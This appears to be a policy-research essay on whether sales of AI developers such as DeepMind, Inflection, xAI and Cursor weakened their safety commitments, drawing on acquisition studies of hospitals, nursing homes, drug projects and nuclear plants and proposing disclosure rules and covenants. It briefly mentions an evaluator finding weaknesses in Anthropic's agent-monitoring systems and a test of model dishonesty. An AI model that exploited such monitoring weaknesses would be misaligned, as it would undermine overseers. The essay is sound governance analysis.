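By 2024 some DeepMind employees believed that Google was breaking the promise by selling cloud services to armed forces. In a letter, they asked their leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and create a new body to keep those users out. Three months later Google had done none of this, according to four people who spoke to Time. Google said its work under a cloud contract with the Israeli government did not involve sensitive or classified military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence.

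Google removed its weapons and surveillance pledge in February 2025. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that in April 2026 Google signed a deal letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Google DeepMind builds Gemini, so the deal would have broken any promise of no military use. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked the company to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, resigned over the deal in June.

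The sale moved this decision from DeepMind's founders to Google's managers, but an independent DeepMind might have decided the same way. OpenAI, which nobody has bought, removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024 and later signed a similar classified deal, as did Microsoft and Amazon. Hassabis, who had negotiated the promise, co-wrote Google's February 2025 announcement defending a policy at odds with it. The announcement argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

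By contrast, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products. An independent developer could therefore refuse such demands if it accepted the consequences. DeepMind had given up that option in 2014, whether or not its founders would have used it.

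In August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the lab. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its technology chief, took over daily operations and now reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan the lab was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy over its research.

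Some London staff have tried to regain influence by forming a union. Their campaign began in May 2026 and stems from Google's removal of the pledge the year before. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service. A recognised union could bargain over working conditions and make a military contract more troublesome for Google, but it would not restore the 2014 promise.

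### Patient data at DeepMind Health

DeepMind Health is an example of a parent company reorganising a subsidiary that had made its own promises. DeepMind founded the unit in February 2016, two years after Google bought DeepMind. The unit built Streams, a mobile app that alerted doctors and nurses to patients at risk of kidney failure, and handled National Health Service (NHS) records to do so. In 2017 the British data protection regulator found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law in how it gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients.

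Many people worried that Google would get these records. DeepMind said on its website that patient data would never be connected to Google accounts or services. It also published its NHS contracts and appointed an independent review panel. The panel's members did not have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and they could order outside research at DeepMind Health's expense. DeepMind required only that they publish a report every year.

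In June 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet, Google's parent company, told it to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could change. The panel recommended finding ways to make public commitments reliable "in the event of a leadership change or decisions taken by their owners". It also asked DeepMind to explain what "never be connected" meant. One research project was already going to use Google's cloud service, which some people might see as a breach.

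Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They wrote that patient data would remain under the hospitals' strict control and that Google's size would help the app reach patients around the world. DeepMind confirmed that it would scrap the panel, at least in its existing form. It said a panel so focused on the UK was unlikely to suit an international business (Silicon UK, *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*). Medical Device Network reports that Google announced no plans for a similar panel or for continuing to publish the contracts.

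DeepMind's explanation was reasonable but incomplete, since an international business could have had an international panel. There may also have been other problems. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relays a report that panel members had questioned their access to information, the force of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google.

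Whether Google broke the promise about data depends on how one reads it. On a narrow reading, DeepMind had promised not to combine patient records with people's Google accounts or use them for advertising, and the move required neither. On a broader reading, DeepMind had told patients that Google would stay out of the arrangement, which could no longer be true once Streams became a Google product. The panel had asked for a clear definition before the move.

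The hospitals had a stronger position than the panel because they had contracts that Google had to renegotiate before it could take over. ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* reports that, of the six hospital trusts involved, only Yeovil District Hospital declined to transfer, saying it did not need Streams at the time. The other five could also have refused. The contracts also limited what DeepMind could do with the data. The regulator said it expected the measures from its audits to stay in place.

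Google owned DeepMind throughout, so the transfer was within one group of companies. But DeepMind gave the transfer as its direct reason for closing the panel, which makes the link between reorganisation and lost oversight clearer here than in the other cases.

### Inflection's promises after its staff had left

In 2023, Inflection made voluntary commitments to the White House to test its models before release, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what its models could and could not do. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any available at the time, and included no terms about a sale of the company.

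In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology in a $650 million deal. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could keep selling the technology, and the company continued under a new chief executive, Sean White. There is no sign that Reid Hoffman's interests in both companies affected the safety commitments.

Inflection had just lost most of the people who built its models when it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, two months after the Microsoft deal. It promised to publish a safety framework by an international summit in France in February 2025, set limits on acceptable risk, and stop developing any model whose risks it could not keep within those limits.

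Inflection was one of eight signatories with no framework in METR's December 2025 count of published frameworks. Most of the other seven, including IBM and Samsung, had not been through anything like Inflection's deal with Microsoft, so the deal may not be why Inflection's framework was missing.

The deal probably made Inflection's safety promises matter less, without the company having to break them. White said in late 2024 that Inflection had stopped competing to build the next generation of models, and it turned to selling AI tools to businesses. The work covered by the White House commitments had largely gone elsewhere, so they applied to almost nothing Inflection still did. An unpublished framework also matters less at a company that no longer trains frontier models.

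The staff moved from Inflection to Microsoft, which had signed the White House commitments and later signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 25% for assigning responsibility for risk to a senior executive, a low score but above the median of 0%. The public may therefore have lost little. But Microsoft did not have to adopt any of Inflection's promises, and a buyer without its own framework could have hired the same people.

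### xAI before and after SpaceX

xAI's record was uneven well before SpaceX bought it. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published a draft framework the following February, covering only future models. It said that it would finish the framework within three months, missed that date, and published the finished version in August 2025. It also released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly, and xAI published a report about six weeks after the release.

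The finished framework did contain some measurable limits. For instance, xAI would release a model only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model asserts under pressure with what it otherwise treats as true. This limit is lenient, but Stelling and colleagues argue that explicit limits are useful because they make later weakening visible. All twelve companies in their study scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.

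It is still unclear whether SpaceX's ownership has changed the framework or the quality of xAI's model reports. No public term of the merger required SpaceX to keep either. A simple comparison would cover the limits in the framework before and after February 2026, the tests reported for each new model, and the delay between a model's release and its report.

Even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to the merger. California's requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model took effect only a month earlier, so if reports came out sooner after February, the law could be the reason. If the reports became less detailed, the loss of many of xAI's founders, which began before the merger, might explain it. Musk also had the final say on safety both before and after the deal, so a sale to an unrelated buyer would be a much better test.

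### OpenAI and Cursor

After SpaceX bought Cursor, whose coding tool ran partly on OpenAI's models, OpenAI told SpaceX in August 2026 that it intended to stop supplying them and proposed a cutoff date of November 12. According to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would use OpenAI's technology in line with its terms of service.

OpenAI extended Cursor's access past the deadline while the two sides talked. In December they reached a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds the more capable Astra models. OpenAI says the agreement has stronger protections covering how SpaceX may use its models and their outputs. OpenAI also improved its own safeguards.

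Within about four months of the notice, SpaceX had accepted tighter terms than the company it acquired had, which was a good result for OpenAI as a supplier. The threat to withdraw was more useful to OpenAI than a right to sue, because OpenAI did not have to wait for SpaceX to break a rule and then prove the breach in court.

But the episode is weaker evidence about safety than it might seem. The companies have not published the new protections. Some may prevent dangerous uses, while others may stop SpaceX from using OpenAI's outputs to improve its own models. OpenAI competes with SpaceX in AI, and its chief executive has feuded with Musk for years, so OpenAI had commercial and perhaps personal reasons to be strict. It could also agree to looser terms later without asking anyone else.

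The hospitals that used Streams had similar bargaining power over the new owner, Google, because they could withhold something it wanted, while DeepMind's review panel could only advise. A frontier developer with its own models is less vulnerable to pressure from a model supplier, but it may depend on a cloud company for computing power or on a few large customers. Those companies could insist on safety terms when ownership changes, if they cared enough to use their bargaining power for that purpose.

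### Purchases by chip makers

In 2026, chip makers bought two AI companies that do not build general frontier models. AMD bought World Labs, whose models create interactive 3D environments and help train robots. DQ Channels reports that the team will continue its basic research while working with AMD's engineers, and that its leader, Fei-Fei Li, becomes AMD's chief scientist and reports to chief executive Lisa Su. The announced plans concern research and hardware, and DQ Channels mentions no safety promises.

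Nvidia made public promises when it agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The promises matter to the site's many users, but Hugging Face mostly hosts models that others have trained. A promise about running the site is different from a developer's promise to test or withhold a dangerous model. Both deals are also too recent to show much about how the buyers will behave.

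### Commitments that grew under a new owner

A buyer can also strengthen a developer's commitments. Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. DeepMind had nothing comparable when Google bought it in 2014. The framework covers Google's main models, so DeepMind's safety researchers now influence a much larger business than they would have at a small independent lab.

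Google's ownership may have helped DeepMind by paying for the staff and computing power that safety testing requires, but it probably did not cause DeepMind to publish its Frontier Safety Framework. Pressure from governments and competitors is a simpler explanation, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published similar frameworks in 2023 as independent companies, and Google signed the Seoul commitments in the same month that DeepMind's framework appeared.

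DeepMind lost its chance of outside control and its promise to avoid military work, but it gained a detailed public framework for testing its models. People who worry mainly about military AI could reasonably think the public is worse off, while those more worried about biological weapons might think it is better off, provided that Google keeps to the framework.

### How much the deals changed

| Developer and commitment | What protected it | What happened | Role of the deal |
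|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind: ethics board with control of AGI | Reported contract with Google | By 2021, mostly Google executives reviewed DeepMind's work | Large, though the deal also created the board |
| DeepMind: no military or surveillance use | Promise from Google | Pentagon gained use of Gemini in 2026 | Moved the decision to Google; independent rivals made similar deals |
| DeepMind Health: patient data kept apart from Google | Public statement and hospital contracts | Google took over the app; hospitals kept formal control of the data | Large |
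| DeepMind Health: independent panel | DeepMind's own decision | Scrapped after the 2018 announcement | Direct, though the move was internal |
| Inflection: White House commitments | Public promise | Little left for them to cover | Probably large, because most of the staff left |
| Inflection: Seoul commitments, made after the deal | Public promise | Not among the frameworks METR counted | Uncertain; several other signatories were also missing |
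| xAI: framework and model reports | State law from January 2026 | Effect of SpaceX's ownership unclear | Hard to judge, because Musk ran xAI before and controls SpaceX |
| Cursor: OpenAI's terms of use | OpenAI's ability to end supply | Stronger terms, according to OpenAI | Direct, because the sale prompted the notice |

Half of the table's rows concern DeepMind and a single buyer, so the table cannot show how often buyers drop commitments. The selection is also uneven because journalists are more likely to investigate a famous lab whose staff are protesting than a small one whose buyer keeps its promises. Several details of the DeepMind case come from unnamed people, and the key contract is secret.

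There is no proper comparison group either. Ideally, a study would match each acquired developer with a similar one that stayed independent and follow both for several years. Rough comparisons suggest that much of the change would have happened without an acquisition. Some of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied became weaker when revised, though most of the companies had not been sold. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use while it was independent, and Anthropic loosened part of its safety policy in 2026.

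Those comparisons are imperfect because independent companies respond to their rivals. If Google accepts military work, OpenAI may feel it must do the same, so the sale of DeepMind could have influenced companies that were never sold. Companies also differ in how clearly they record changes. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of revisions and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment. Separating the effect of a new owner from industry-wide pressures would require many more deals to study and a more reliable measure of safety than the wording of a company's promises.

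## Measured effects of acquisitions on safety in other industries

Hospitals, nursing homes, nuclear plants and drug companies are sold more often than AI developers, and researchers have compared outcomes before and after these sales. The results differ by industry and buyer. Most of the evidence of harm concerns American hospitals and nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and often a lot of debt, and usually sell them within a few years.

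### How researchers measure the effect of a sale

A hospital's infection rate can rise after a sale for reasons unrelated to the new owner, such as a bad winter or a change in how doctors record infections. Researchers therefore use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change at acquired hospitals with the change over the same years at similar hospitals that were not acquired.

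*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) gives rates of infection after certain operations, per 10,000 hospital stays that included one of those operations.

| | Before the purchase | After the purchase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals bought by private equity | 10.8 | 21.6 | +10.8 |
| Similar hospitals | 17.5 | 12.6 | −4.9 |

*Estimated effect = 10.8 − (−4.9) = 15.7 extra infections per 10,000 stays*

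After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers estimated that acquisition led to 16.0 more infections. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 2.3 fewer infections to 34.2 more. The infection rate at the acquired hospitals doubled, but the increase could be due to chance because the interval includes zero. Few patients had the relevant operations, and few of those patients got infections.

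The method assumes that both groups of hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the sales. Researchers cannot observe this, but they can check whether the groups had similar trends before the sales. Kannan and colleagues found no significant difference in the earlier trends for complications. They still do not claim to have proved that the purchases caused the harm, because private equity firms choose which hospitals to buy, perhaps for reasons that also affect safety.

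### Hospitals bought by private equity

The main measure in the same study combines infections, falls and other complications that patients develop in hospital. It is more reliable than the figures for surgical infections because it covers many more patients. The researchers used 2009 to 2019 records from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. They compared 662,095 stays at 51 acquired hospitals with about 4.2 million stays at 259 hospitals of similar size, type and region that private equity had not bought.

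In the three years after a purchase, complications rose by 4.6 per 10,000 stays relative to the other hospitals (95% interval 2.0 to 7.2). The increase equals 25.4% of the acquired hospitals' earlier rate, or about one extra complication for every 2,200 stays. Bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins) rose by 37.7%, even though the hospitals placed 16.2% fewer lines.

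Deaths in hospital fell slightly at the acquired hospitals compared with the others, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. Kannan and colleagues suggest that the acquired hospitals were treating lower-risk patients and transferring more people elsewhere. In *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions*, Cerullo, Yang and colleagues (2022) found lower mortality among heart attack patients at private equity hospitals, and Kannan and colleagues give a similar explanation for that result. Buyers can also change who comes to a hospital. In *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, Jiao (2025) found that acquired hospitals' share of births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, fell by 12%.

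Kannan and colleagues thought staff cuts might explain the extra complications, and in 2025 they published a study of staffing with two other researchers. It compared emergency departments and intensive care units at 49 acquired hospitals with those at 293 others (HealthDay, 2025). According to Medical Economics, the acquired hospitals cut salary spending in these departments by 16% to 18%, and deaths in their emergency departments rose by 13.4%.

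This explanation fits intensive care less well. Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports that staffing fell there too, but with no significant difference in mortality. The acquired hospitals also transferred more of their sickest patients, which could have kept some deaths out of their mortality figures.

### Deaths in nursing homes

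*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes in the United States between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The researchers followed 4.2 million Medicare patients who went to a home for a short stay, usually after hospital treatment, and counted deaths during the stay and the next 90 days.

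A simple before-and-after comparison with other homes showed a small increase in the death rate of 0.3 percentage points, or about 2% of the average rate. But the acquired homes had started to admit healthier patients, so their death rates should have fallen if the quality of care had stayed the same.

To separate the effect of a nursing home from how ill its patients already were, the researchers compared patients who lived at different distances from homes owned by private equity firms. Patients tend to choose a nursing home nearby, and how close they live to a private equity home has little to do with how ill they are. The researchers estimated that going to a private equity home raised the chance of death by about 2 percentage points, or 11% of the average rate.

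The estimate ranged from 9% to 12% of the average when the researchers counted deaths over periods from 15 days to a year. This shows that the result does not depend on the choice of 90 days, though the range is not a confidence interval. The result does assume that distance affects a patient's survival only through the choice of home, and nobody can fully test that assumption.

Gupta and colleagues again point to staffing. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a purchase, while the number of registered nurses increased. This may explain why deaths rose proportionally more among lower-risk patients, who need less medical treatment but still rely on assistants for help with moving and washing. Debt may also have contributed, since the homes' interest payments more than tripled and the decline in quality was concentrated in homes with larger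 financial liabilities.

Other researchers have found less harm. Huang and Bowblis, whose 2019 study Gupta and colleagues discuss, found little evidence of worse care for long-stay residents of five chains in Ohio, though they did not examine deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that private equity increased the availability of nurses where homes faced strong competition and reduced it where they did not. *Care or Profit?*, a 2025 review by Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues, found only 12 studies since 2000 that met its criteria.

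### Drug projects that stop after a purchase

A new owner can also stop a project. In the early 2000s, the drug company Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone treatment for rare conditions such as infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a potential competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) use the title term for purchases like this one, made to prevent future competition.

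The researchers followed 16,015 drug projects, of which 22% belonged to a company that was later bought. About a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped with the buyer's own work, meaning the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition in the same way. They compared these projects with acquired projects that did not overlap and with projects that were never acquired.

Overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely than other acquired projects to show signs of development in any given year after the purchase. The gap was 4.1 percentage points (standard error 1.9, 95% interval roughly 0.4 to 7.8), so its direction is much clearer than its size. The effect was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs, where the buyer had more to lose from a new one.

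Cunningham and colleagues tested innocent explanations for why projects were dropped after a purchase. The projects were not already slowing down beforehand, so the buyers had probably not just picked up failing companies cheaply. The buyers did not seem to want the inventors either, since only 22% of them ended up working for the buyer. Purchases of overlapping projects clustered just below the size at which companies must notify US competition authorities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. They do not conclude that these deals are bad overall, because the hope of selling to a large company may encourage people to start new projects.

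This study measures whether work continues, not whether anyone is harmed. It is relevant when a direct competitor buys an AI developer, because the buyer might shut down models that compete with its own. The buyer has less reason to end safety research, which rarely takes customers from it, but if it already has a safety team, it might close the acquired team as a duplicate.

### Sales followed by no harm or better safety

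Private equity does not seem to make every kind of care worse. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) compared 24,397 Medicare patients whose doctors' practices were bought with 121,939 similar patients elsewhere. In the 18 months after a purchase, hospital admissions that good primary care might have prevented hardly changed, with an estimated increase of 0.2% and an interval from a 4% decrease to a 5% increase. Emergency visits fell by about 1.4%.

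*Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg, 2026) examined German hospitals that changed owners between 2012 and 2016, regardless of the type of buyer. For heart attacks, it compared 125 acquired hospitals with 821 that kept the same owner. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the 30-day death rate at acquired hospitals fell by 1.24 percentage points relative to the others, with an interval of 0.44 to 2.04. The death rate for stroke did not change significantly.

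German hospitals receive fixed prices for treatment, so one that is losing money can't charge more to pay for new equipment. Bayindir and colleagues think the buyers provided the money. Acquired hospitals became 6.6 percentage points more likely to have a cardiac catheterisation laboratory, where doctors can reopen a blocked artery. This evidence is somewhat weaker than the evidence on deaths, because acquired and comparison hospitals may already have been diverging in their use of these laboratories before the sales.

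Of these industries, nuclear power is the most like frontier AI in that its worst accidents are very rare and extremely harmful. Around half of America's commercial reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power companies after states restructured their electricity markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety at these reactors improved compared with reactors that were not sold, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it.

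There were no meltdowns, so Hausman used warning signs, including fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and initiating events, which are disruptions that could lead to an accident (LSE, 2014). The new owners also produced more electricity. A plausible reason for both changes is that an independent power company earns nothing from a reactor that has shut down, so it has a commercial reason to prevent even minor faults.

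The sales coincided with the end of price regulation, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new owners. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai also raised several problems when they tried to replicate the finding, and Hausman responded in *Comment* (2019).

| Study | What was bought | Main result after the purchase | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | 51 US hospitals | Complications up 25.4% | 2.0 to 7.2 extra per 10,000 stays |
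| Gupta and colleagues | 1,674 US nursing homes | Deaths up 11% | 9% to 12% over different periods; not a confidence interval |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Drug projects that overlapped with the buyer's | 23.4% less likely to show development in a year | Drop of about 0.4 to 7.8 percentage points |
| Dixit and colleagues | US primary care practices | No clear change in preventable admissions | 4% fewer to 5% more |
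| Bayindir and colleagues | 125 German hospitals | Heart attack deaths down 1.24 percentage points | Drop of 0.44 to 2.04 points |
| Hausman | About half of US commercial reactors | Fewer warning signs of accidents | Disputed in a replication |

### How well the comparison with AI holds

Private equity firms often resell a hospital within three to seven years, while the main buyers of AI developers have been technology companies that want to use the models themselves. Google covered DeepMind's losses for years, much as the German buyers paid for new equipment. A buyer short of cash could behave more like the owners of the indebted nursing homes. xAI had billions of dollars of debt when SpaceX bought it, but the purchase gave it a richer parent, so its safety spending could rise or fall.

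Harm is also much harder to measure in AI. Medicare defines a complication the same way for every hospital, whereas AI developers choose many of their own tests and can change them. Researchers could follow Hausman's example and count warning signs, such as safety incidents, models released before promised tests were finished, and departures from the safety team. The incident reports that California and New York require may eventually help. It would still be unclear how closely these signs track the risk of a catastrophe.

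The nursing home study shows how easily a change in what a company does can distort comparisons of its safety before and after a deal. Inflection stopped competing to build the most advanced models after most of its staff left for Microsoft. If it had fewer safety incidents afterward, that would not mean it had become more careful. Researchers would need to compare developers doing similarly dangerous work, just as Gupta and colleagues had to compare similarly ill patients.

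Regulation sets a higher minimum standard in these other industries than in AI. American hospitals need licences, Medicare pays them less if they have too many complications, and in some states officials must approve their sale. Complications still rose after private equity purchases, so rules and penalties did not fully protect patients. Nuclear operators face even closer supervision, which may have stopped new owners from compromising safety. AI laws mostly let developers write their own safety frameworks, which gives a buyer more freedom to weaken safety. This difference in regulation does not show how many buyers would do so.

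The biggest difference is how often harm occurs. Hospital complications are common enough for researchers to detect a change within three years, but the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent may never have happened. Suppose, for illustration, that an independent developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that a sale doubles this to 2%. If researchers followed 20 acquired developers for three years, they would have a 30% chance of seeing no catastrophe, compared with 55% if the sales had not raised the risk. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence about whether the sales had made AI more dangerous.

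None of these studies tests whether a buyer kept the seller's promises. A better comparison for that question would be companies that made public commitments before a sale, such as Ben & Jerry's or certified B Corporations, which meet a nonprofit's social and environmental standards. Researchers could list each company's commitments on the day of the sale and check how many were still in force three years later.

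The evidence supports the view that a change of owner can affect safety within a few years, for better or worse. It also gives outsiders a reason to watch staffing and budgets after an AI developer is sold, since these can change before any harm is visible. But it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for AI. The 25.4% rise in hospital complications, for example, is measured against a known rate before the purchase, and nobody has an equivalent rate for AI catastrophes.

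## Whether a sale should require disclosure and protection of safety commitments

Because the effect has not been measured for AI, the argument for a rule about sales depends mainly on who bears the risk and who decides.

### The case for a rule

People outside the company bear most of the risk of an accident. Suppose a testing programme costs a developer $100 million a year and removes a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would cost other people $5 trillion. The programme prevents $500 million of expected harm a year, far more than it costs. But if the developer is worth $200 billion, its owner can lose at most that amount, so the owner's expected loss without the programme is only $20 million a year. An owner who cared only about money would close the programme and come out $80 million a year ahead.

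Directors' duties do little to correct this. The seller's directors must look after stockholders, and once a buyer owns all the shares, it is the only one. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that the law should give wholly owned benefit corporations protection resembling a fiduciary duty, because a parent can otherwise mistreat a subsidiary that has a social mission.

Independent developers have the same incentives, so these two points justify general safety rules more than a rule about sales. But a sale can replace the owner, the board and the charter on the same day, and the new managers never made the old promises. A sale is also a convenient time to set conditions, because both companies want to close the deal.

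A rule that covered every bidder would also make the board's job easier. In the earlier example, a lab had a $20 billion bid from A, which would keep the lab's safety framework, and a $22 billion bid from B, which would scrap it. If every buyer had to keep the framework for three years, B might offer only $21 billion. B would still win, the stockholders would get $1 billion less, and the framework would last at least three more years. The directors would not have to choose between the framework and their duty to stockholders.

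Few people have published proposals specifically on the sale of AI developers. New York's legislators came close with the transfer clause they later deleted. Other authors write about oversight more generally. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps: a developer publishes who makes its decisions, then signs a contract that lets an outsider stop it, and finally a law makes the arrangement permanent. The paper calls for only the first step now, because a developer can take it on its own.

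Fried and Reiter doubt that many companies will choose to install mission guardians who can overrule investors. They expect that if only one or two do, rivals will take up the profitable work those companies refuse. This is a reason to prefer a law covering all frontier developers over promises by a few.

### Publishing the buyer's plans

The least demanding rule would require a developer to list its safety commitments before a sale and the buyer to state its plans for each. Britain's Takeover Code similarly requires a bidder for a public company to state its plans for the target's business, including its employees, headquarters and research.

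The Takeover Panel, which enforces the code, tightened these rules after Kraft bought the chocolate maker Cadbury in 2010. Kraft had said during the bid that it expected to keep Cadbury's Somerdale factory open. Soon after winning control, it announced that the factory would close, and the Panel publicly criticised Kraft.

A bidder must now have reasonable grounds for the intentions it states. If it departs from them within 12 months, it must explain why, and at the end of the 12 months it must report whether it carried them out. It can also give a binding undertaking for a fixed time, and the Panel can ask a court to enforce it. When SoftBank bought the chip designer Arm in 2016, it undertook to at least double Arm's British workforce within five years.

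An AI developer's list of safety commitments could give the date of each one, the person responsible for it, and when the developer last acted on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want similar details from anyone who claims to control an AI system, including whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop it. Suppose a developer has promised outside evaluators three weeks to test each new model before release. A buyer that planned to cut this to one week would have to say so in a signed statement. The FTC or a state attorney general could publish these statements 30 days before the sale closes and fine buyers for false ones.

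B could still drop the framework, and an ordinary board would still have to favour the higher bid. But researchers who disliked B's plans could leave before closing, which would make the lab worth less to B. Customers and officials would also have time to respond. According to Fried and Reiter, even Anthropic's Trust had a right to only five days' notice of certain major transactions under the charter in force before the company went public.

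The main weakness is that monitoring lasts only a year, so a buyer could keep every commitment until it ends and then drop them all.

### A covenant that lasts beyond closing

A covenant in the merger agreement can last longer, but someone has to enforce it. After closing, the sellers have been paid, and the buyer controls the company that received the promise.

Unilever and Ben & Jerry's dealt with this problem in 2000 by creating a board that the buyer did not control. According to Fried and Reiter, Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats, and nine independent directors chose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission and for protecting its brand. Unilever ran the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

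The board could sue in Ben & Jerry's name, including against its parent company. Under the merger agreement, a breach counted as irreparable harm and entitled Ben & Jerry's to an injunction. The agreement guaranteed charitable donations for at least ten years and apparently set no end date for the board's powers.

For about 20 years, Unilever and the board of Ben & Jerry's settled their disputes in private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because the board objected to sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever opposed the decision. The chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, whom Unilever had appointed, used the announcement to promise that the company would stay in Israel, against the board's wishes.

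In June 2022 Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights to the business in Israel and the occupied territory. The board sued after the deal closed. A federal judge refused to block it, finding that the board had not shown irreparable harm, even though the merger agreement had been written to resolve that point. The two sides settled in December 2022, but the board sued again in 2024, claiming that Unilever had broken the settlement. Unilever denied this.

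Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum set a nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's directors, which removed the chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the parent had chosen. Magnum says its changes comply with the merger agreement, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. The foundation, a charity that Ben & Jerry's funds, joined the case after Magnum stopped paying it. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit against Unilever, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

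The covenant protected the board for about 25 years, much longer than any AI safety framework has existed. But the board could not direct the staff, the website or the budget, and litigation was too slow to stop Unilever's deal with Zinger. An AI covenant would therefore need an enforcer outside the company with its own money, and it would have to bind later buyers of the lab. It could also set a fixed payment for each breach, because the damages from a skipped safety test would be hard to prove.

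The covenant would need more precise wording than most safety frameworks have. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to use outside evaluators "when available and feasible" and Google DeepMind's to use them "as appropriate". A buyer could satisfy either promise while doing very little. A commitment that "at least two outside evaluators will test every new frontier model for three weeks before release" would be much easier to enforce.

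The enforcer would also need to know what happens inside the company. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access as employees, with public reports at least every three months. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, but a buyer could drop that promise too unless a covenant protected it.

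### Holding the new owner to old promises

A covenant needs the buyer's agreement, but even without one, an enforcement agency can treat the target's public promises as still binding after the sale, as the FTC did when Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp.

Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp in February 2014. WhatsApp had promised to collect little data about its users and not to use it for advertising. In April, Jessica Rich, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to both companies that WhatsApp had to keep its promises after the sale. Breaking them could violate the federal ban on deceiving consumers. Facebook would need users' express consent to use data WhatsApp had already collected for purposes that contradicted those promises. For data collected later, Rich recommended letting users opt out.

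In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other details with Facebook. Existing users had 30 days to stop Facebook from using the information for advertising and product suggestions, but they could not stop all the sharing. The FTC brought no public case over the change.

The European Commission did fine Facebook, but for giving misleading information during the 2014 merger review. Facebook had said that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts automatically. The Commission found that this had been possible at the time and that Facebook's staff knew it. The €110 million fine, imposed in May 2017, was less than 1% of the purchase price, and the merger remained valid. Fines like this could still support a disclosure rule. If buyers had to describe their safety plans on merger forms, a buyer that lied could face a penalty even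 if no law required it to keep the safety commitments.

Rich's distinction between old and new data could work for AI models. A buyer might have to apply the developer's framework to every model trained before the sale for as long as the model was in use, but could announce different rules for later models. People who had relied on the old promises would keep their protection, and the buyer would not have to follow the same policy forever.

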